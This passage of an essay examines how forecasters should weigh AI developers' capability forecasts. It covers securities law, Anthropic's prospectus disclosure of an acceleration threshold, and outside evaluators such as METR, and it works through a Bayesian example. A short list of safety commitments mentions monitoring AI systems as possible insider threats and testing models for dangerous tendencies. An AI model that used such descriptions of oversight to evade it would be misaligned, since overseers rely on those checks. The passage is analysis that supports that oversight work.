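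That is a fair question, because anyone can defend almost any view by explaining away the statements that don't fit it. But the low revenue forecasts were a poor guide to what followed. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, nearly half of what the company had expected for all of 2027.

### What happens to companies that forecast badly

Frequent financial results and annual audits soon expose a listed company's inaccurate forecasts, and the managers responsible can lose credibility, pay or their jobs. If the share price falls sharply after the company misses a forecast, shareholders may also sue and argue that the managers knew the forecast was false.

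AI developers face much weaker penalties for missing a capability forecast. Nobody audits the outcome, and if the forecast was vague, it may not be clear that they missed. Altman has said that OpenAI missed earlier goals "miserably", yet O'Brien gives the company's value in June 2026 as $852 billion. Investors evidently care more about what OpenAI has built than whether it was built on time.

At Anthropic, ordinary shareholders would also struggle to remove anyone for a bad forecast. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters put to shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally choose a majority of the directors. This arrangement protects the people who make the company's forecasts, though it may also protect its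 public mission from shareholders who want quick profits.

The exception is a forecast that a developer uses to decide how much to spend. Amodei has said that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for growth that never came. That is a harsher penalty than listed companies normally suffer for missing their guidance, but Anthropic would risk it by buying too much computing power, not by giving wrong dates in essays and interviews.

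### The safe harbour for forecasts

US law gives companies some protection when an honest forecast turns out to be wrong. Congress created this "safe harbour" in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company labels it as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could make the result different, if the forecast was immaterial, or if the person suing can't prove that the executive responsible knew it was false or misleading.

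The safe harbour therefore does nothing to discourage sincere over-optimism. A chief executive who joined an AI company because she expected rapid progress can publish an early date with little legal risk as long as she believes it. The safe harbour also creates no duty to update a forecast, so an old date can remain on a website after the company has stopped believing it.

The statute's safe harbour excludes statements "made in connection with an initial public offering", a company's first sale of shares to the public. It also covers only companies that already have to file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which a company going public for the first time usually doesn't. Amanda Rose, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, writes in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* that it is unsurprising that such companies don't share projections with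 the public.

Once a company is listed and files regular reports, the safe harbour can cover its new forecasts. After its share sale, Anthropic could therefore publish dated forecasts at less legal risk than in its prospectus. But the statute protects only forecasts about certain subjects, including a company's finances and management's plans for its products. "We plan to release an automated researcher in 2028" would probably qualify. A court might decide that "AI will outperform Nobel Prize winners by 2028" does not, because it is a claim about the whole industry.

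### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to write its prospectus without this protection, and it warned investors about a wide range of risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

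The warning that matters most for AI forecasts changed twice in two weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for AI-driven acceleration. On 10 November it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

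The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could meet it by building models able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic doesn't think its models are close to that. It relied on the other route, "dramatic acceleration", which has these conditions:

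- "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared both with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest it sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models;
- it is plausible that automated research or engineering, and not just more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling;
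- if the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a developer normally gains a factor of three each year from more computing power and another factor of three from better methods, or nine in total. At double the rate, it would gain a factor of 81 (nine times nine) in a year, so a factor of 18 would not count as doubling.

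The words "or expect" allow Anthropic to meet the threshold with a forecast. This makes sense because benchmark scores show how fast research was going some time ago, and a company that waited for them might act too late. But it also makes the determination partly capability guidance, and unusually vague. Zinner points out that Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

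On 9 November, the day before the determination, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. This is compatible with the determination, which is about where the company's research is heading rather than a single model. Someone who read only one of the two statements could easily get the wrong impression.

No comparable statement from OpenAI is public. The company announced on 8 June that it had confidentially filed a draft with the SEC. O'Brien quotes its explanation: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it". OpenAI hadn't decided when to sell shares and said it might be a while, because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

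### What Anthropic has to do at the threshold

Under its policy, Anthropic doesn't have to stop developing AI when it meets the threshold. It promises instead to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for threats from insiders, including AI systems;
- test systematically whether its models have dangerous tendencies;
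- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- report on all of this, with a review by at least one independent expert.

Some of this work began well before November. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched the security projects.

An earlier, stricter version of the policy tied each level of capability to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, including security that could withstand well-resourced attackers, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development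 if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but its rivals are so close that this condition is unlikely to be met.

The change makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that it has met a threshold. When an admission could have led to a pause, the company had a strong motive to set a high standard of proof. Now an admission mainly leads to more security work and more scrutiny. Anthropic's statements about thresholds may have become more honest as a result, but because they have milder consequences for the company, they are also weaker evidence that it takes them seriously.

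### Does legal liability make the statement more credible?

Liability affects the three parts of Anthropic's statement differently. "May imminently meet" is very hard to prove false. If Anthropic had taken another two years to reach the threshold, an investor could hardly have sued over the word "may". If it had said nothing and then announced a dramatic acceleration a month after selling its shares, a lawsuit would have been much easier to imagine. So lawyers have good reason to include any moderately plausible risk, and the 69,800 words suggest that they did. A forecaster should read "may imminently" as evidence that Anthropic took the possibility seriously, but not as a probability of 50% or more.

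The statement that Anthropic has made a determination is more credible, because it describes something the company has already done. If Anthropic hadn't made one, the statement would be false, and executives would be taking a large legal risk for little benefit. The admission that Anthropic had missed an earlier acceleration is also more credible, for the same reasons. It is embarrassing, and the company presumably added it because a warning that something "may" happen can mislead investors if it has already happened.

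The law gives much less support to the expectation behind the determination. An investor would have to show that Anthropic didn't really expect the acceleration, or had no reasonable basis for expecting it, and much of the relevant evidence is confidential. The government hasn't checked the expectation either. The front page of the prospectus says that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

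Investors may also have liked the news. An accelerating developer is more dangerous but also more likely to beat its competitors, so this isn't the kind of self-damaging statement Todd's critic wanted to hear. The best reason to believe the statement is METR's separate estimate of a doubling. However, METR doubted that Anthropic had reached the threshold much earlier. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't reached it by mid-July.

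Securities law may have affected the timing of Anthropic's disclosure more than its content. Two days after the determination, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Without a share sale under way, the public might have had to wait for the next risk report. Liability probably led Anthropic to disclose a claim about the present sooner, but it also gave the company a reason to leave out dates and numbers, which forecasters need most.

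### Are outside evaluators like auditors?

Outside evaluators could make up for some of this vagueness. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared the evaluators to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI has also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But unlike bank examiners, who are backed by a regulator's legal powers, AI evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they examine.

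Anthropic's policy describes a more formal review, in which outside experts read and publicly criticise its risk reports. The table compares this review and METR's eleven-week study with a financial audit.

| | Financial audit | Review of Anthropic's risk reports | METR's study inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders check | Past results, against common accounting rules | The company's evidence and reasoning about risk | Recent progress and its causes |
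| What the company can keep from them | Nothing they need for a clean opinion | Only what it must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights | Anything covered by a request it declines |
| What it can keep from the public | Nothing that accounting rules make it publish | Trade secrets, dangerous details, private data and legally restricted material | Any non-public information |

In some ways the review of risk reports is stricter than an ordinary consultancy contract. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company's independent trust has to approve them. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Reviewers can't reveal confidential material, but they can say whether the redactions were justified and whether any redaction matters to a disagreement. This is valuable because readers can learn that a redaction hides something important even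 if they can't learn what it is. METR's review of the August report worked this way.

The policy requires a full review only when a significantly redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Since Anthropic based its determination on future models, it could argue that this rule doesn't apply yet. But Anthropic also lists an outside review among its promises for the threshold, so that argument would look evasive.

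The biggest difference from an audit is the lack of a common standard. An auditor applies rules the company didn't write, whereas Anthropic wrote its own threshold and decides whether that threshold has been met. It also issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Anthropic admits that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review and calls its approach an experiment.

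An audit gives investors reliable results to compare with a company's earlier guidance, although even a perfect audit can't show whether next year's guidance is right. Evaluators could do the same for AI if they recorded a developer's private forecasts, measured progress in the same way each year and published the errors. So far, METR has seen Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic removed them from the published report.

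## How should a forecaster combine developers' statements with trends?

AI developers have published too few dated forecasts for an outside forecaster to estimate the variance weights that analysts use for company guidance. She can instead ask how likely a developer would be to make a particular statement if progress were fast, and how likely if it were slow. If the two probabilities are equal, the statement gives her no reason to change her forecast.

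### What managers add to a statistical forecast

Many companies already combine insiders' judgement with a trend, because they have both a statistical sales forecast and managers who know things that aren't in the model. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Blattberg and Hoch studied five business forecasting problems and found that a combination of model and manager always beat either alone. On average, the combination explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, an improvement of 16%. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), which reviews this research, reports that managers' forecasts accounted for about a quarter of the variation that the models didn't explain.

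*Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009) examined forecasts of monthly drug sales by about fifty experts and also found that a mix of the model's and the expert's forecasts was usually the most accurate. The experts who deserved the most weight were experienced and departed only modestly from the model. The more often actual sales fell between the two forecasts, the closer the best weights came to 50:50.

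However, managers' adjustments typically make forecasts too optimistic. This happened at a UK healthcare company, even though its managers were good at spotting which statistical forecasts were wrong and their changes improved accuracy overall. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* also reports that large downward adjustments helped, while upward ones, especially small ones, made forecasts less accurate on average.

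Sales managers can compare their forecasts with results every month, while AI developers have had only a few dated forecasts come due. So this research doesn't justify giving a developer's date half the weight. But it does show that a biased insider can improve on a good statistical forecast, so forecasters have a reason to look for a method that uses what developers know.

### A procedure

A forecaster who reads a new statement by a developer can take five steps:

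1. Classify it as a forecast, a goal, an executive's remark, a spending plan or a warning.
2. Operationalise it, by writing down a test, a success rate and a deadline that would settle whether it came true.
3. Correct the date for how late similar statements have been.
4. Calculate when the capability would arrive if the trend continued, using more than one plausible rate.
5. Estimate how likely the developer was to make the statement under each rate, and change the odds on the rates accordingly.

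Writing the steps down has some value in itself. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, describes research in which people made fewer needless adjustments to a statistical forecast when they had to record their reasons. In another experiment, people were better at judging how large an adjustment should be after breaking the problem into easier parts. Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, where the forecasts had no consequences.

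### An example: 160-hour tasks in six months

Suppose a developer says that in six months its model will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, or four weeks of work. By METR's measure, the best public models are at 27 hours.

The words "will complete" make this a forecast rather than a goal.

To make the claim testable, she has to decide which tasks it covers, and this can matter more than anything else she does. If the developer means tasks like METR's, the model's time horizon has to grow about sixfold. If it means ordinary work inside the company, where Greenblatt thinks horizons are a third to a half as long, today's horizon is only 9 to 13.5 hours and has to grow 12- to 18-fold. Evaluators may also struggle to run the test. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure", and paying several skilled people to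 spend a month each on the same task would be expensive. The rest of the example assumes that the developer means METR's tasks.

Next she corrects for delay. Under Todd's rule, something company leaders promise in six months takes six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as they said.

The trend forecast starts with the number of times the horizon has to double:

doublings needed = log₂(160 ÷ 27) = 2.57

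At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, reaching the capability the developer forecast would take 9.2 months. At a doubling time of seven months, roughly the average over the longer history, it would take 18.0 months. Meeting the developer's own date would require a doubling every 2.3 months, which is faster than either trend.

Both trend dates fall between six and 18 months, so the correction for delay can't help her decide which trend to believe. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her average forecast is 13.6 months.

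She can now treat the statement as evidence about which trend holds. Suppose she thinks there was a 40% chance that the developer would say this if the faster trend held, and a 20% chance if the slower one did. The likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 20, or 2, and she multiplies her odds by it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Her odds on the faster trend go from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of two in three. Her average forecast falls to ⅔ × 9.2 + ⅓ × 18.0, or about 12.1 months. If she thinks the developer would have said the same thing under either trend, perhaps because it is about to raise money, the ratio is 1 and her forecast stays at 13.6.

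| Likelihood ratio | Chance of the faster trend | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 13.6 months |
| 2 | 67% | 12.1 months |
| 4 | 80% | 11.0 months |
| 10 | 91% | 10.0 months |

Even a ratio of 10 leaves her forecast four months later than the developer's date, because she has considered only two trends and neither gets there in six months. If she thinks progress might speed up sharply, she should include that as a third possibility. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to a doubling time of 2.3 months and 45% to each of the two original trends, and thinks the developer would make the statement 60% of the time if progress sped up that much. The statement raises the chance of the sharp speed-up to 18% and lowers her average forecast from 12.8 months to 11.0.

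The developer's statement is also less useful when the forecaster already has good evidence about the trend. In December 2026 she should probably favour the faster trend, since METR has just measured it. If she already gives that trend an 80% probability, a statement with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises it to 89%, and her average forecast falls by less than a month.

### Why the average can mislead

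An average of 12.1 months is a strange forecast, because neither trend predicts that the capability will arrive then. A two-in-three chance of about nine months and a one-in-three chance of about 18 would be more informative.

Forecasters have made this mistake with real AI trends, as Todd did in his early forecasts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a similar compromise. At the time, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The longer trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the forecaster raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. METR's figure had passed 24 hours by November, although METR had changed its tasks.

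Keeping the trends separate also lets the forecaster check progress against each one before the deadline. Three months after the statement, the horizon should be about 66 hours if the developer is on course, 48 on the faster trend and 36 on the slower one. One measurement might not distinguish 48 from 36, but measurements of several new models probably would.

A forecaster should decide in advance how different results would change her forecast. Redwood Research did this for Anthropic's forecast, setting out how Greenblatt would change his mind if progress in 2026 was slower than he expected, about the same or faster. If it was faster than he expected but too slow for powerful AI by early 2027, he thought he should move his forecast earlier and Anthropic should probably move its forecast later. Without a plan like this, both sides could easily claim that the same result supported them.

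### Where does the likelihood ratio come from?

The ratio of 2 in the example is a judgement, and another forecaster might reasonably choose 1.2 or 4. Past delays offer some guidance. If the faster trend holds, the six months the developer forecast will turn out to be nine, a fairly ordinary delay. If the slower trend holds, they will turn out to be 18, which is at the edge of what Todd found. If the time leaders forecast grows by half about twice as often as it triples, the ratio is about 2.

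The weight of a developer's statement also depends on what the developer has seen. It would be less likely to promise 160 hours if early tests of the model had gone badly. A statement about 2028 can't rest on such tests, so its likelihood ratio should be closer to 1. Even good private data may not reduce uncertainty much, since METR reports that Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret theirs.

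A forecaster can test her ratio by imagining that the developer had said nothing. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) use this argument in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* to explain why they give some weight to AI company researchers who expect automated research soon. They argue that if nobody at the companies thought AI could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it wouldn't happen. Some researchers do expect it, so their expectation must be at least weak evidence that it will.

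In the example, if the developer had a 40% chance of making the statement on the faster trend and a 20% chance on the slower one, it had a 60% chance of staying silent on the faster trend and an 80% chance on the slower one. Six months of silence should therefore have lowered the forecaster's probability of the faster trend from 50% to 43%. If she wouldn't have changed her forecast after that silence, she shouldn't change it much after the statement either.

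Hearing that "someone at an AI company" expects fast progress is much weaker evidence than hearing it from a particular person. Suppose 20 researchers each independently have a 20% chance of making a bold prediction if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. A bold prediction from any particular researcher is then twice as likely if progress is fast. But the chance that at least one of the 20 makes one is 99% if progress is fast and 88% if it is slow, a ratio of only 1.1. Silence from all 20 would be about ten times as likely if progress were slow. Kokotajlo and colleagues' argument holds in this case, but they are also right not to put much weight on these predictions and to note that many other researchers expect slower progress.

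### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a forecaster raises her probability for the faster trend from 50% to 67% after METR publishes a new result. A week later the developer announces its forecast, and she raises that probability to 80%. If the developer had only extended METR's graph, she has counted one result twice, and her average forecast is 11.0 months when it should be 12.1.

Sales forecasters do this too. According to *Forecasting*, managers often make a statistical forecast worse by adjusting it for something the model already includes.

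*Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* suggests a way to avoid this by dividing an expert's forecast into a part that a model could reproduce and a part that comes from the expert's own intuition. A forecaster could estimate what a well-informed outsider would have said in the developer's place and treat only the difference as new information. If public data imply nine months and the developer also says nine, its forecast adds almost nothing. If the developer says six, the three-month difference might reflect private test results or optimism.

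The problem gets worse with several developers, because the right combined forecast depends on how much of their evidence they share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes two forecasters who each give an event a two-in-three chance. If both started at 50% and changed their forecasts after seeing the same coin flip, the combined forecast should still be two in three. If they saw separate flips, it should be four in five, because each flip doubles the odds.

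So if a second developer also promises 160-hour tasks in six months, the forecaster needs to know whether it has evidence of its own. If it does, and the ratio is again 2, the probability of the faster trend rises from 67% to 80%, but it stays at 67% if both developers are relying on the same evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) concludes more generally that averaging works well when experts' information overlaps, but moves the forecast too little when they know different things.

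Developers' forecasts are partly independent. Each developer has its own unreleased models, but their staff read the same research and often believed in fast progress before they joined. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) adds that when experts talk to each other before reporting, their forecasts become more alike, which changes how informative their average is to a decision-maker even if nobody is biased. An outsider can't easily undo this because, as *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out, any weight she gives to a forecast applies to both its private and its shared information.

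Averaging developers' dates can therefore make the forecaster far too confident. Suppose four developers' dates each have an error standard deviation of six months. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average's error is three months. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.7, it is 5.3 months, barely better than for a single developer's date. Averaging also doesn't remove optimism that all four share.

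Outside forecasts can overlap in the same way. The methods that Lifland and colleagues compared in November relied heavily on the same recent acceleration at Anthropic, so most of them would be wrong if it turned out to be temporary.

### Corrections learned in a fast period

A correction for delay can go out of date within months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, new data had led them to a preliminary estimate of about 75%. The February estimate also depended on the method, since averaging individual predictions instead of categories of prediction gave 75%. Something forecast to take six months would take just over nine months at 65% of the expected pace and eight at 75%.

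A more serious weakness of Todd's rule is that nearly all the statements behind it came due while AI was improving quickly. If the doubling time went back from 3.6 months to seven, the same progress would take almost twice as long. Unless leaders noticed and became more cautious, what they promised within six months might then take about 12 to 35 months. A forecaster who thinks a return to the slower trend is plausible should use a longer correction for that case.

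### From capabilities to jobs and growth

A developer might be right about 160-hour tasks and still tell us little about how many people will lose their jobs. METR's measure favours work whose results a computer can check. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, explains that models are harder to train by reinforcement learning when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as it is when a researcher chooses a new direction. A month-long job may include many such choices.

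Employers also have to buy the system, reorganise work around it and satisfy their customers and regulators. Suppose the forecaster gives the capability a 67% chance of arriving within a year, a 50% chance of then extending to messier work and, if it does, a 50% chance of being widely adopted by employers in the following year. The chance of all three is about 17%.

Success at forecasting capabilities doesn't seem to carry over to these other questions. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, and found that its technical predictions mostly held up while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. Nardo argues that forecasters gained their reputations largely by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, and that this method often doesn't work for political change. The same caution should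 apply when a developer with a good record of predicting benchmark results predicts unemployment.

### Four policies compared

Most people will follow a simple policy rather than estimate a likelihood ratio for every statement they read. The table shows what four such policies imply if the developer promises 160-hour tasks in either six months or three. The discount policy doubles the time the developer gives, because doubling is the middle of Todd's range.

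| Policy | Developer says six months | Developer says three months |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the date | 6 months | 3 months |
| Discount it | 12 months | 6 months |
| Use it only as a check | 13.6 months | 13.6 months, but re-examine the trend |
| Ignore it | 13.6 months | 13.6 months |

People who take developers' forecasts nearly at face value can point out that leaders' short-range dates have recently been more accurate than most experts', and that trend extrapolations lag when progress speeds up. They can also cite METR's study of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz considers consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI have been saying. Taking developers nearly at face value makes most sense for a model they can already test. But it also gives a developer complete control over the forecast, so if the developer halves its predicted time to a capability, the forecast halves too.

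Discounting lets a forecaster accept what developers say about the direction of AI without accepting their dates. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes between direction and speed when assessing the view that AI will soon automate its own development. Williams defends responsible scepticism but thinks it would be wrong to dismiss this view as the work of charlatans, since well-informed people with good forecasting records take it seriously. In the example, doubling the date gives almost the same answer as a likelihood ratio of 2, but the three-month column shows that this is a coincidence. With a discount, an exaggerated claim still makes the forecast earlier, whereas a forecaster who used a likelihood ratio could decide that the developer would make the claim whether or not it was true, and leave her forecast unchanged.

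The research on sales gives some support for using developers' statements only as a check, since managers were good at noticing which statistical forecasts were wrong. If the developer says six months, both trends fall within the usual delay and the forecaster leaves her forecast unchanged. If it says three, the usual delay gives a range of three to nine months, and even the faster trend is slightly too slow to fit. She should then ask whether the developer means easier tasks, has found a better method or is exaggerating. This check might have helped Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project anticipate this year's acceleration. Its weakness is that she learns nothing from a statement when the trends fall just inside the range.

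The best argument for ignoring developers' statements is that they change the forecast very little. In the example, a statement with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves it by a month and a half. The choice of trend can matter much more. In April, Kokotajlo changed his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which would bring 160-hour tasks forward from about 14 months away to ten. A forecaster with limited time might do better to study METR's data than an executive's interview. Ignoring developers' statements also helps her avoid the anchoring bias that a prominent date can cause, and she doesn't have to invent a likelihood ratio that nobody can check.

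Trends have problems too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to replace a company's programmers, and that experts disagree about whether each doubling will come faster than the last. Developers may be the first to learn the answers. A forecaster who ignored all their statements would have to ignore even a unanimous announcement that progress had stalled.
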